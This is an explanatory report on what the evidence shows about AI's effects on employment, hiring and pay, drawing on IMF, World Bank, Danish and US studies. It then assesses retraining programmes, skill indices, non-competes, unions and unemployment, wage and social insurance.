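| Goods-producing industries | +2 | −4 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −6 | −1 |
| Education, health and public administration | +13 | −12 |
| Leisure and other services | +6 | +7 |

A barista would probably fall into the bottom right-hand cell. Employment there grew by 7 percent, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 1 percent to a rise of 16 percent. The clearest shift is in exposed occupations, where young people lost jobs in sectors like finance and gained them in sectors like health. A young person who doesn't get an office job at a bank seems at least as likely to take one at a hospital as to work in a coffee shop.

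The table can't answer the question, because it mixes graduates with everyone else their age, doesn't track individuals between jobs, and would miss part-time baristas. Singapore has figures for graduates specifically. In 2025, 74.4 percent found full-time work, down from 79.4 percent the year before. That is a substantial drop in one year, but the figures don't show what the other graduates are doing or whether AI caused the drop.

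## Whether the effect shows in total employment and pay

A country can have fewer entry-level jobs for young people without a fall in total employment. In January 2026, the IMF reported that automatable occupations had fallen behind in US regions with high demand for AI skills. On 15 October, Georgieva wrote that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" so far, though the nature of work was changing and would probably change faster. Both statements can be true because the January result compares regions, while the October statement is about whole economies.

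### How a regional loss can vanish from the national total

The regional gap of 3.6 percent that Jaumotte and colleagues found is compatible with very different national outcomes. Suppose a country has two regions, each with 10,000 automatable jobs, and only employers in the first start asking for AI skills. All three of these outcomes produce the same gap:

| | Jobs in the region with AI | Jobs in the other region | National change |
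|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs disappear | 9,640 | 10,000 | −360 |
| Jobs move | 9,817 | 10,183 | 0 |
| Only the other region grows | 10,000 | 10,373 | +373 |

National statistics would show a loss only in the first case.

Gains in other occupations can also hide a loss. If banks cut 500 clerks and hospitals hire 500 nurses, total employment stays the same, though hardly any of the clerks will have become nurses. Something similar may have happened in South Korea. Lee (2026), in *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서*, cites Bank of Korea figures showing that from July 2022 to July 2025, workers aged 15–29 lost 211,000 jobs, almost all in industries highly exposed to AI, while people in their fifties gained 209,000. Together, the two groups had a net loss of only 2,000 jobs. Korean experts disagree about how much of the shift AI caused, and in an ageing country some jobs would move to older workers even without AI.

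The effect may also be too small to notice. Even if the whole regional gap were a national loss, it would amount to about 1.1 percent of all jobs over five years, or roughly 0.2 percent a year. A slightly weaker economy or a change in immigration could easily change employment by that much. Central banks also tend to cut interest rates when unemployment rises, which helps other employers hire. Total employment is therefore a poor measure of a technology's early effects.

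Totals for employment and pay are also a poor measure of who gets hurt. On a panel with Georgieva in Bangkok, Bank of Canada governor Tiff Macklem compared AI to freer trade, which made the world richer overall, although many people lost their livelihoods when manufacturers moved abroad (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*).

### "The net impact is positive"

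On the same panel, the day after her blog post appeared, Georgieva said AI's net impact on jobs "is positive", but that the new service jobs didn't pay much. Earlier that week, according to allAfrica's *Ai to Affect 60 Percent of Global Jobs* (2026), she had cited an IMF study that found a positive net effect on employment in the parts of the United States it examined, with much of the growth in lower-paid work.

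She was presumably referring to the January estimate for all new skills, since AI skills alone did not raise overall employment. So "no apparent impact" describes the IMF's findings better than "positive".

Georgieva also told the panel that young people who would once have taken routine professional jobs were "now serving coffee in Starbucks". Earlier that week, allAfrica reported, she had warned that the decline of routine entry-level jobs could limit young people's chances to gain experience and advance. The US survey data on where young people work don't clearly support the Starbucks claim.

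Some of the jobs she counted as gains come from building AI rather than using it. allAfrica lists data centre construction among the growing areas, and Kurtenbach mentions services for people who profit from the investment boom. National employment figures combine these gains with any losses among office workers. If investment in data centres fell sharply, these gains could disappear within a year or two, while firms would keep the software that lets them manage with fewer clerks.

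### Job advertisements in 19 Asian economies

In the blog post where she saw no apparent impact, Georgieva also cited IMF research that found employer demand in Asia and the Pacific had fallen by about 10 percent in occupations highly exposed to AI. The research is a chapter of the IMF's regional economic outlook, published the same day. It uses monthly data up to April 2026 from about 40 million online job ads in 19 economies, ranging from low-income to advanced.

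According to Lee, the economists compared the number of ads for more and less exposed occupations within the same country, industry and month. A bad spring for all Philippine banks, for example, would reduce ads for both groups and so largely leave the comparison unchanged. They also adjusted for whether people can do the job from home. Ads for the two groups rose and fell almost together until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and ads for the more exposed occupations fell behind in 2024 and 2025.

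The 10 percent is therefore a relative decline, though Georgieva's wording makes this easy to miss. If job ads rose from 100 to 120 for less exposed occupations and from 100 to 108 for exposed ones, the exposed occupations would be 10 percent behind (108 / 120 = 0.9) even though ads for both had increased. Divya Kirti, an IMF economist who presented the research in Bangkok, gave programming as an example of an exposed job and contrasted it with managing relationships with suppliers and business partners, as 林 reported in *IMF談亞洲徵才* (2026).

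More surprisingly, the decline stopped. The IMF economists compared it with estimates by METR, a research organisation, of the longest tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Demand fell at about the time AI could handle one-hour tasks, but didn't fall further once AI could handle tasks of about a day. Kirti concluded that employers "do still want people in these jobs", but want them to use AI to do more, according to Liu (2026) in *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship*.

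Two findings support this view. Job ads for exposed occupations increasingly list skills such as prompt design and building AI agents. And the roughly 6 percent of firms that seek AI skills have increased their hiring faster than other firms, even in exposed occupations. But as with the French firms that adopted AI, companies that were growing anyway may have been quicker to try new technology. The IMF economists also judged that the fall in demand had so far outweighed the new opportunities, and even where demand has levelled off, it remains 10 percent below its old relative position.

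An average decline of 10 percent can hide much larger declines in some occupations. Judging by Lee's description, the IMF economists sorted occupations only by exposure to AI, which may put lawyers and call centre agents in the same group. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* separates them by how much AI complements their work. Ads for call centre agents fell by 24 percent relative to ads for machine operators, while ads for lawyers, teachers and architects followed roughly the same trend as ads for less exposed jobs.

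However, the World Bank found that demand for exposed jobs dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, more than a year before the IMF economists saw a decline. Hardly any call centre could have replaced its staff that quickly, so, as with junior hiring in the United States, employers were either anticipating AI or cutting back for another reason.

### Why fewer ads needn't mean fewer workers yet

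Job ads measure new hiring, and most people who work in an occupation were hired years ago. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, 15 percent of whom leave each year, and employers normally replace all 150. If they hire 10 percent fewer people, they take on 135 a year. After *t* years, the number of workers is

900 + 100 × 0.85^*t*.

Employment is then 985 after one year (a fall of only 1.5 percent), 961 after three years and 944 after five. It eventually falls by the full 10 percent, but this takes longer if workers in exposed occupations become more reluctant to leave their jobs, as young Americans have.

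This helps explain why employment can look healthy while demand for new workers weakens. ILO (2026), a July brief from the International Labour Organization, found that employment in highly exposed occupations was still growing across South-East Asia, with no sign of large-scale losses. In some of these occupations, growth was weaker among young workers than older ones.

Malaysia may be an exception to the pattern of slow hiring without dismissals. According to ISIS Malaysia, a research institute, claims for loss of employment have roughly tripled since 2022. Occupations more exposed to AI account for most of the rise, and a disproportionate share of it comes from employers ending jobs. But the number of claims also depends on how many workers know about the scheme and use it, and the institute calls its findings "far from a final verdict".

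The effect in poorer Asian countries looks small so far. This may be because firms there have been slow to adopt AI, or because the jobs it affects were never advertised online.

### Danish workers who use chatbots

The best evidence on pay comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation. The latest survey, from late 2024, has responses from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, and the records run to December 2024.

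Denmark is a good place to look for early effects because workers there use chatbots about as much as Americans do, firms can hire and fire almost as cheaply as American firms can, and most people in these occupations negotiate with their employer every year.

The study compares how pay changed for people who use chatbots and for similar people who don't. If users' pay rose from 40,000 to 43,000 kroner a month and non-users' pay from 38,000 to 40,850, both rose by 7.5 percent and the estimated effect is zero. That is close to what Humlum and Vestergaard found for earnings, hourly wages and recorded hours. Their margins of error rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for people who reported large gains in productivity, and none of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect. (An earlier version of the paper, Humlum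 and Vestergaard (2025), ruled out effects larger than 1 percent, and news reports may still quote that figure.)

Small time savings help explain why the study finds no effect on pay. In the 2025 version, users saved an average of 3 percent of their working time. The study would detect the rise in pay if employers passed on all of that saving, but if they passed on half, the 1.5 percent rise would be within the margin of error. Hours need not change either, since 85 percent of users spend the time they save on other tasks, some of them new, such as checking what the AI has written.

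The clearest change was more occupation switching among chatbot users, often into IT support or office work. By the end of 2024, the extra switching amounted to about 4 percent of a full-time job per user. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Multiplying the two gives a gain of only about 0.5 percent for the average user (0.04 × 12), which the study could easily miss in average pay. The switchers may also be unusually ambitious people who would have moved up without a chatbot.

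The comparison can't detect an effect that is the same for users and non-users. If chatbots make bookkeeping so cheap that clients pay every accountant less, both groups earn less and the estimate is still zero. The study is therefore good evidence that using a chatbot didn't change a person's pay much by 2024, but weaker evidence that chatbots had no effect on the labour market as a whole.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations as in the United States, but Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hadn't cut junior jobs more than others. This conflicts with the American study of firms that advertise for someone to build generative AI into their work. Those firms probably use AI much more extensively than a Danish office that encourages its staff to try a chatbot. In addition, about 40 percent of Danish workers have used chatbots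 at work even where the employer does nothing to promote them, so the study compares partial users with heavier users, which makes any effect look smaller.

### The missing office jobs in the United States

The study that comes closest to showing an effect at the national level is a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo (summarised in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers calculated that if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, the United States would now have about 33.4 million of these jobs. It has 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or 4.5 percent.

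White-collar employment is about 1.5 million jobs below its old trend. It has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, and the other 800,000 are jobs that the trend predicted but employers never created. The decline doesn't show in total employment, which rose by 3.7 million over the same period because the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

The report has some advantages over the other studies. It counts jobs rather than ads, its figures are recent, and a job that moves from Boston to Omaha doesn't affect the result. But it has no comparison group, so its result depends on whether the old trend would have continued. The gap grew over roughly seven years, by about 215,000 jobs a year, or 0.65 percent of white-collar employment. If growth would have slowed by that much anyway, that slowdown accounts for the whole gap.

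Such a slowdown is plausible. Levanon (2026), an economist at the Burning Glass Institute, noted in March that the US working-age population had stopped growing and that immigration policy was strongly affecting the labour market. However, a shortage of workers should affect every kind of employer, and the rest of the economy still added 4.4 million jobs, so demographics can explain slow overall growth better than the decline in office work.

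The report also mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree as possible causes. The timing supports these explanations, at least for the early part of the decline. White-collar employment started falling in the spring of 2023, about five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few firms could have reorganised their offices around it. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), a summary from February, puts the start earlier, in late 2022. It also notes that finance, information and business services have kept increasing their output with fewer staff. This could be because AI is doing some of the work, or because firms hired too many people in 2021 and found they could do without them.

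The February summary counts jobs by sector. If the November report does the same, it would count a bookkeeper who moves from a bank to a hospital as a lost white-collar job.

The report's figures on entry-level jobs relate more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, entry-level jobs' share of ads was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20 percent of ads in such an industry, they would have made up 18.4 to 19.4 percent that year. The difference is modest, but it appears in the industries where one would expect AI to have an effect.

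### Chatbot data and AI agents

Most of this evidence is about weaker AI than firms could buy in late 2026. The IMF's data on US regions end in 2023 and the Danish records end in 2024. The Danish survey covered chatbots, which mostly help with a task while the worker stays in charge. An AI agent can carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. An accountant who uses a chatbot to write emails faster still has a full day's work, but if an agent can reconcile the accounts overnight, the firm may need fewer accountants. The Danish result is therefore very weak evidence of how agents will affect pay.

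The Asian job ads run to April 2026, when AI could handle tasks of about a day, so they are much more relevant. If demand for workers fell in proportion to what AI can do, it would have kept falling, but it didn't. This is good evidence against the simplest forecasts of mass unemployment.

But demand may have levelled off because most firms hadn't yet adopted the better AI. Even in the Danish workplaces that did most to promote chatbots, only 28 percent of workers used them every day. The ILO found that few clerical and administrative workers in South-East Asia use generative AI, although their jobs are among the most exposed. As agents spread, demand should hold up if employers still need people alongside them, but start falling again if employers have only been slow to adopt. The faster hiring at firms that ask for AI skills is some evidence that employers still need people, though these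 are only 6 percent of firms and may be unusual.

The IMF economists don't assume the pause will last. Besides a slow path and a more disruptive one, Lee describes a scenario in which the effects on jobs arrive all at once in the next recession. A firm with growing sales has little reason to dismiss people whose work AI could do, since it can give them other work. When sales fall, it may cut those jobs first and not refill them in the recovery. National employment figures would then show a large drop, but economists would struggle to tell how much of it AI caused, because recessions destroy office jobs anyway.

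## Training, education and moving between jobs

The IMF's advice on skills depends on whether a country has too few people with new skills or too few firms that want those skills. To tell the two apart, Jaumotte and colleagues built a Skill Imbalance Index for 36 countries, which compares each country's potential demand for new skills with its potential supply.

### How the Skill Imbalance Index works

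To estimate demand for new skills, the economists took the number of workers in each occupation and assumed that, in each one, employers advertise jobs and ask for new skills as often as American employers do. In a hypothetical country, professionals hold half of all jobs. If 20 percent of American ads for professionals and 4 percent of other American ads list a new skill, and all occupations advertise equally often, the country's potential demand is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 4, or 12 percent. If the American figure is 10 percent, the country's demand relative to the United States is 1.2.

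The economists estimated the supply of new skills from recent graduates. They counted the graduates in each field of study and assumed that the same share of them have new skills as in the United States. Suppose this gives 12,000 graduates a year in a country with 500,000 people aged 20 to 24. That age group covers five years, so the economists multiply by five to get 60,000, or 12 percent of the group. If the American figure is 20 percent, relative supply is 0.6.

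The index is the difference between the two, divided by the largest difference for any country in the sample. If that is 1.2, the invented country scores

(1.2 − 0.6) / 1.2 = 0.5.

The United States always scores 0, because its demand and supply are both 1. A score of 0 therefore means only that a country has the same balance as the United States, not that it has enough skilled workers. Luxembourg has the largest gap, because it hires many of its skilled workers from abroad and has few graduates of its own. Without Luxembourg, every other score would move further from 0, even if nothing in those countries changed.

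Sweden has a high score, so Jaumotte and colleagues recommend that it train more adults, teach IT in every field of study, strengthen science and engineering, and perhaps use outsourcing and foreign-born workers. Ireland has plenty of suitable graduates, so its priority is to help firms use them by offering incentives for innovation, making it easier to start a business, promoting exports and improving access to finance.

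The advice makes less sense for some other countries. These are their positions among the 36, going by the order of the countries in the note's charts:

| | Potential demand | Potential supply | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 2nd | 29th | Train more people |
| Brazil | 34th | 35th | Train more people |
| Mexico | 35th | 34th | Train more people |
| Ireland | 9th | 1st | Help firms use skills |
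| Poland | 16th | 2nd | Help firms use skills |
| United States | 14th | 19th | (benchmark) |

Georgieva grouped Brazil and Mexico with Sweden as countries with high demand and low supply. But demand in Brazil and Mexico is among the lowest in the sample, and is high only relative to their even lower supply. Ireland's demand, which the note calls modest, is higher than America's. If Brazil followed this advice and trained many more people, they might find few firms ready to hire them. The note also recommends that emerging economies work on demand and supply together, which suits Brazil much better.

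### Are graduates and jobs the same everywhere?

The economists built the index on the assumptions that an accountant in Türkiye needs Power BI as often as one in Ohio, and that a Polish engineering graduate is as likely to know it as an American one. The limited overlap between the American list of new skills and those for Brazil, Denmark and South Africa is some evidence against this. The economists also left low-income countries out of the index because the assumption about graduates seemed less reasonable there.

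If a country's firms are slow to adopt new technology, the index will overstate demand for new skills, and the government may train people for jobs that don't exist yet. If the country's universities teach less software than American ones, the index will overstate supply.

The assumption also makes the index a poor measure of progress. If Sweden taught data analysis to every history student, its score would stay the same, because the calculation would still give Swedish history graduates the American share of new skills. Retraining adults wouldn't change the score either, since supply covers only recent graduates. And if every accountant in Ireland started using Power BI, Ireland's demand would not rise. A country's score changes only when its mix of occupations, its number of graduates or their fields of study change. The index is a reasonable rough description of an economy's structure,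 but a government shouldn't use it to judge its training policy.

The Skill Readiness Index, which covers 23 countries, does take account of adult learning. It averages four measures:

- graduates with new IT skills
- graduates with other new skills
- the share of adults who take part in job-related learning
- adults' test scores in literacy, numeracy and problem-solving.

The economists first convert each measure to a common scale, on which an average country scores 0.5 and a country one standard deviation above the average scores about 0.67. Ireland, Finland and Denmark come top, while Chile, Italy and Hungary are near the bottom. (The main text of the note describes three components and 24 countries, but the chart and the annex have four and 23. The number of components matters because graduates make up half of the index with four and a third with three.)

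### What should students learn?

The IMF's call to teach skills that complement AI is hard to turn into a curriculum, because those skills change as AI improves. A child who starts secondary school in 2026 will probably not look for a graduate job until the mid-2030s.

The note has some evidence for a more specific proposal, teaching IT in every field of study. In nearly 18 million American worker profiles, people in every field listed new IT skills. Graduates in computing, science and engineering account for nearly 60 percent of skills in building AI, but skills in using it are spread much more widely. Many firms will buy ready-made AI tools instead of hiring people to build them. A nurse or lawyer who can use these tools well may therefore be more useful to the economy than another programmer.

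This is in slight tension with the advice to strengthen science and engineering degrees. The economists concede that AI's effect on demand for IT specialists is ambiguous, and software developers' share of job ads has already fallen. Giving all students some IT skills is safer than persuading more of them to become developers.

A degree seems to help workers gain new skills. Of the workers who list new skills, 85 percent have at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 60 percent of those who list only older skills. But someone who graduated in 2005 can't have learned to use ChatGPT at university. Many of these people must have picked up their new skills at work or on their own, so their education may have helped by giving them the ability to keep learning. Employers may also give graduates more of the jobs that involve new tools.

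For young people, the note recommends better career guidance and more apprenticeships and internships. Apprenticeships and internships could replace some of the practice that beginners used to get from routine work, but firms have a reason to offer too few. Suppose an apprenticeship costs a firm $20,000 and makes the apprentice worth $10,000 a year more to any employer in the industry. Even if the firm pays her no more than before, it loses $10,000 if she leaves for a competitor after one year. The training is still worthwhile for the economy, because she will use it for decades. A subsidy could cover the firm's expected loss.

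Older workers need chances to learn too. Brollo and colleagues give the example of Singapore, which offers all adults unconditional training grants throughout their working lives. The grants let someone who can't borrow for a course retrain before losing a job. But a full-time clerk with children would still have to find time to study and work out which course would lead to work. Brollo and colleagues mention the scheme in a single sentence and give no evidence on whether it raised earnings. They also suggest that early retirement may suit some older workers better than retraining.

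### Training for a particular industry

The best results come from *sector-based* programmes, which train people for jobs in a local industry that is hiring, such as health care or IT. They usually combine a recognised certificate with coaching, help finding a job and close contact with employers. In their advice on AI, Brollo and colleagues cited earnings gains from these programmes of 14 to 38 percent in the year after training.

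These figures come from *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021), which reviews four American evaluations with 6,465 participants. Each programme screened its applicants, and a lottery then decided which of those who passed got a place, so greater motivation among the trainees can't explain the gains. However, the gains apply only to people who would pass the screening, which could include a drug test and minimum standards in reading and maths.

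| Evaluation | Training | Gain in second year (percent) | Latest gain (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year Up | Six months of classes and a six-month internship, mostly in IT and finance, for ages 18–24 | 39 | 34, in year 5 |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | Three programmes in IT, health care, construction and manufacturing | 29 | not measured |
| WorkAdvance | Four providers in IT, health care, manufacturing and other industries | 14 | 12, after six to seven years |
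| Project Quest | One to three years of college courses, mostly in health care | slightly negative | 15, in year 11 |

People need something to live on while they retrain. Project Quest's participants earned less at first because most were still studying. Most of the lasting gains came from better-paid jobs, and the number of people working changed little in the long term. After 18 months, 46 percent of people offered a place at Year Up had a job that paid at least $15 an hour, compared with 15 percent of those not offered one. The programme cost a net $23,135 per person and brought society benefits of $38,484 within five years.

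Less specialised programmes have done worse. Job Corps, YouthBuild and New York's Young Adult Internship Program each raised earnings by less than 10 percent after three to four years. Traditional federal programmes for adults also had smaller effects than the best sector-based ones.

These successes may be hard to repeat on a large scale. Among the WorkAdvance providers, Per Scholas raised second-year earnings by 26 percent, while St. Nick's Alliance had almost no effect. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, summarised the same evaluations in *Sectoral Employment Programs as a Path to Quality Jobs* (2022) and suggested that Per Scholas did best because it had years of experience and strong relationships with employers. A government that expanded training quickly would have to rely heavily on newer providers.

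There is also good reason to doubt that an office worker who loses her job to AI would gain as much. Most participants had low incomes and no degree, and many weren't working when they applied. The gains are relative to what similar people earned without the programme, not to participants' old salaries. If a clerk lost a $45,000 job and without the programme could find only a $30,000 one, a 20 percent gain would bring her to $36,000, which is $9,000 less than she used to earn.

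Year Up, which had the largest gains, placed people under 25 in entry-level IT and finance jobs. These are some of the jobs where hiring of young people has since weakened most. A new programme would need to choose different occupations, or at least check that employers still want beginners.

Trainees may also take jobs that other people would have got. If a hospital fills ten vacancies with trainees instead of ten other applicants, the training looks successful in a trial, even though the number of people with good jobs is the same. Katz and colleagues expect less of this in growing industries that are short of staff. They cite a French experiment in which job-search help substantially displaced other job seekers where unemployment was high, but not where it was low. Training therefore probably benefits society less in a slump, when the most people need it.

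### Retraining workers whose jobs AI can do

Two recent American studies deal more directly with workers exposed to AI or automation. Both use records from programmes under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the main federal law on job training, and neither is a randomised trial.

In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) compared workers in about 108,000 periods of training between 2012 and 2023 with similar people who only got help with their job search. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were among the most common exposed workers, according to an interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025). After training, workers from exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches. Trainees had previously averaged around $10,000 a quarter, so this is a gain of roughly 15 percent. Workers from less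 exposed occupations gained about a third more.

Exposed workers who trained for "AI-intensive" occupations gained only about $1,040, 29 percent less than those who trained for other work. The study calls an occupation AI-intensive if AI could do many of its tasks, whether or not anyone in it uses AI. An office clerk who trains as a bookkeeper could therefore count as moving into AI-intensive work. This makes the finding better evidence on the value of leaving exposed occupations than on the value of learning to use AI.

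The study leaves out anyone who had no earnings in any of the three quarters before or after the programme. If training helped some people find work at all, or kept others out of work for longer, the estimate does not include that effect. Occupations were on record for only 22 percent of the training periods. Caseworkers also help decide who gets training, and they may choose people who would have done better anyway.

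Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) later revised *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* and added data for 2024. In the revised version, the gains for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24, mainly because more of them moved into less exposed occupations. Courses in skills that complement AI contributed less to the increase.

The timing could mean that retraining became more valuable as AI improved. But employers were also unusually short of staff in some of those years, and the earlier version had already linked high returns to tight labour markets. When firms struggle to fill vacancies, they may be more willing to hire someone with a new certificate and no experience. American firms have been hiring less since then, so the $3,000 may not last. However, a review by Card and others of more than 200 evaluations suggested that such programmes work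 better when unemployment is high.

The other study is less encouraging. In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) analysed over 23 million WIOA records from 2017 to 2023 and found that the programmes rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation. Many participants returned to their old field. Their pay recovered, but Jacobs and Canedy suspect that some of the recovery would have happened anyway. If someone who normally earns $10,000 a quarter drops to $7,000 after losing a job and then gets back to $10,000, a before-and-after comparison shows a $3,000 gain even if the training did nothing. The comparison group in the study by Hyman and colleagues should remove much of this problem.

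The two studies also seem to disagree about whether trainees move to safer work, perhaps because they define "safer" differently. Jacobs and Canedy measured how routine a job is, which predicted earlier automation well. A customer service representative who becomes a forklift driver moves to work that is much less exposed to AI but perhaps no less routine.

Jacobs and Canedy found that employer-led programmes, especially apprenticeships, had the highest success rates. This fits the results of the sector-based trials, although apprentices may do well partly because firms pick the most promising applicants. Apprentices also have a job from the first day, while people who complete an ordinary course still have to find one.

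Workers in exposed jobs do not all need the same help. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, a January 2026 paper, scores 356 occupations by how well their workers could manage a change of job. Many of the occupations most exposed to AI score relatively well, which is some reason to concentrate public money on the exposed workers who would struggle most. However, a high score is a prediction, not evidence that those workers found new jobs.

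### Moving to where the jobs are

A retrained worker may still live in the wrong place, which is why the IMF's advice includes affordable housing and remote work. For evidence, Jaumotte and colleagues extended their regional regression for new skills. In simplified form, the effect of one more percentage point of job ads with new skills is

β₁ + β₂ × *policy*,

where *policy* is 1 in places with a strict rule or strong institution and 0 elsewhere. Suppose β₁ is 2.5 and β₂ is −0.5 for strict limits on building. New skills would then raise wages by 2.5 percent per point where building is easy and by 2 percent where it is hard.

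Relaxing the limits would not necessarily raise the second figure to 2.5. Places with strict limits on building also tend to differ in their industries, geography and wealth, any of which could explain the gap. The economists state that their analysis "does not estimate the causal effects of policies". They use an instrument meant to isolate the effect of new skills, but have nothing comparable for building rules, contracts or unions.

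Wages rose less with new skills in commuting zones that had stricter land-use rules, and employment followed a similar pattern. This is at least plausible, because a clerk has no financial reason to move if a job in another city pays $500 a month more after tax but rent there is $600 higher. More housing would lower the rent and let more people move to better jobs. It would do less for those who stay because of family, and remote work might suit them better.

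Wage gains were also larger where eight- and nine-year-olds did better in maths tests, which the economists use as a sign of a good neighbourhood. The children took the tests before the new skills spread, so the new jobs can't have caused the better scores. But places with good schools also tend to have well-educated parents, who may be quicker to learn new skills.

### Non-competes and companies bought for their staff

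A *non-compete* is a contract that stops employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. If a data analyst can't move to a rival, her skills spread more slowly and her employer has less reason to give her a raise. Jaumotte and colleagues found that new skills raised wages less in American states with stricter non-competes, and they recommend restricting such contracts.

The measure covers whole states, which makes it especially hard to separate the effects of contract law from those of other differences between states. California has long refused to enforce most non-competes, for example, but it also has Silicon Valley and some of the world's best universities.

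Restricting non-competes can also discourage training, because a firm is more willing to train an apprentice if a contract keeps her from leaving after a year. Katz and colleagues argue that firms already provide too little training in skills that workers can use at other firms. Governments that restrict non-competes may therefore need to pay for more of this training.

A firm that can't hire the people it wants may buy the company they work for. Jaumotte and colleagues cite press reports that Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and Apple bought Xnor.ai in 2020 partly to get AI staff. They suggest that non-competes and limits on skilled immigration encourage such deals, so restricting non-competes could make some of these deals unnecessary.

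To see what happens after a deal, the economists searched the transcripts of American companies' calls with investors for phrases such as "talent acquisition". Buyers that had used such phrases in the three years before a deal asked for fewer new skills in their job ads afterwards, while other buyers showed no clear change. This fits the idea that the first group had bought the skills instead of hiring for them. But these firms may instead have been hiring unusually fast before the deal and would have slowed down anyway.

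The main text of the note says that patenting rises after such deals, but the more detailed box reports that the difference in patents between the two groups isn't statistically significant, and that the firms that mentioned talent were already more innovative before the deals. The note therefore provides little evidence that these deals increase innovation. They can still harm workers and customers if a dominant firm buys up the specialists its rivals need. The note doesn't measure how often that happens, but its recommendation that competition authorities look at these deals is sensible.

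### Unions in America and Germany

Jaumotte and colleagues also want firms and unions to work together on helping staff adapt. Their regional results for the two countries differ:

- In the United States, new skills brought slightly smaller employment gains in areas with more union members, but the difference isn't statistically significant.
- In the quarter of German regions with the fewest union members, new skills raised wages and reduced employment. In regions with more members, the employment effect was significantly better and the wage effect slightly weaker.

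The American result is too imprecise to show whether unions help or hurt. The economists read it as a sign that closer collaboration between unions and firms could increase job gains, but the estimate doesn't support this. The German pattern is more informative, and would make sense if unions there accepted smaller raises in return for keeping people employed.

But German regions differ in more than union membership. The membership figures date from the early 1990s, just after reunification, so they may partly reflect differences between east and west. Regions with many union members may also have had more large factories, which can retrain staff and move them to other jobs more easily than small firms can. The charts compare the least unionised quarter of regions only with the next quarter, so they don't show what happened where unions were strongest.

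The German results for retraining are similar but weaker. New skills reduced employment in regions where few people took part in retraining or apprenticeships. The effect was better in regions with more retraining, but the difference could be due to chance.

The Wisconsin Regional Training Partnership, an association of employers and unions in Milwaukee, provides more direct evidence that unions and employers can run good training together. It was one of the programmes in the Sectoral Employment Impact Study, and it designed courses of two to eight weeks for jobs that local firms needed to fill. In the second year, people who won a place through the lottery earned at least 27 percent more than those who didn't. This shows that one joint programme worked for low-income job seekers. It doesn't show that unions protect workers from AI, which is a broader claim with much less evidence behind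 it.

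## Income support for workers who lose their jobs

A clerk who loses her job has to pay rent long before retraining can lead to a new salary. In their January 2026 recommendations, Jaumotte and colleagues addressed this problem in one sentence, calling for stronger social protection and unemployment insurance. Brollo and colleagues went into more detail in the older note on fiscal policy, where they discussed three kinds of support and estimated how well they would cushion a wave of automation.

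### One job loss under three systems

*Unemployment insurance* pays people who lose a job part of their old wage for a limited time. *Wage insurance* makes up some of the difference if their new job pays less. *Social assistance* goes to households with low incomes, whatever their work history. In a guaranteed minimum income scheme, for example, the payment shrinks gradually as the household earns more.

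Suppose a clerk earning $900 a week loses her job, spends 30 weeks out of work and then takes a job at $600 a week. Unemployment insurance pays half her old wage for up to 26 weeks. Wage insurance pays half the gap between her old and new wages until two years after she lost her job. Social assistance guarantees her $300 a week, minus 50 cents for each dollar she earns. These figures and benefit rules are hypothetical, though the rules for unemployment insurance and wage insurance resemble American ones.

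| Income in dollars | Per week, weeks 1–26 | Per week, weeks 27–30 | Per week, weeks 31–104 | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 0 | 0 | 600 | 44,400 |
| Unemployment insurance | 450 | 0 | 600 | 56,100 |
| Wage insurance | 0 | 0 | 750 | 55,500 |
| Social assistance | 300 | 300 | 600 | 53,400 |

Her old job would have paid $93,600 over the two years. Each kind of insurance is worth a little over $11,000 to her, but only unemployment insurance arrives when she has no other income. Even with both, she would have only $67,200, or 72 percent of what she used to earn. Social assistance pays less in total but helps in weeks 27 to 30, after unemployment insurance has run out. If her husband earned $700 a week, however, social assistance would pay her nothing, because it depends on household income.

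Wage insurance can also reward a quick return to work, whereas unemployment benefits stop when a worker takes a job. If she took the $600 job after 10 weeks instead of 30, she would lose 16 weeks of unemployment benefits, worth $7,200, but gain 20 weeks of wage insurance, worth $3,000. Brookings' *Wage insurance* (2016), by the economist Robert Litan, favours counting the two years from the job loss to encourage a quick return to work.

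Neither kind of insurance helps graduates who never get a first job. They have no previous wage to replace, and Brollo and colleagues note that minimum contribution periods typically exclude temporary workers and people entering or re-entering the labour market. The American payroll studies suggest that firms are cutting junior jobs mainly by hiring fewer people, so insurance does not cover many of the people for whom the evidence of harm from AI is strongest.

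American benefits also last only 26 weeks in most states. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that the system is meant to replace lost income temporarily, not to help people move from a shrinking occupation into a different one. Casselman (2026) reports in *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses* that labour experts doubt unemployment insurance will cover many of the workers most at risk.

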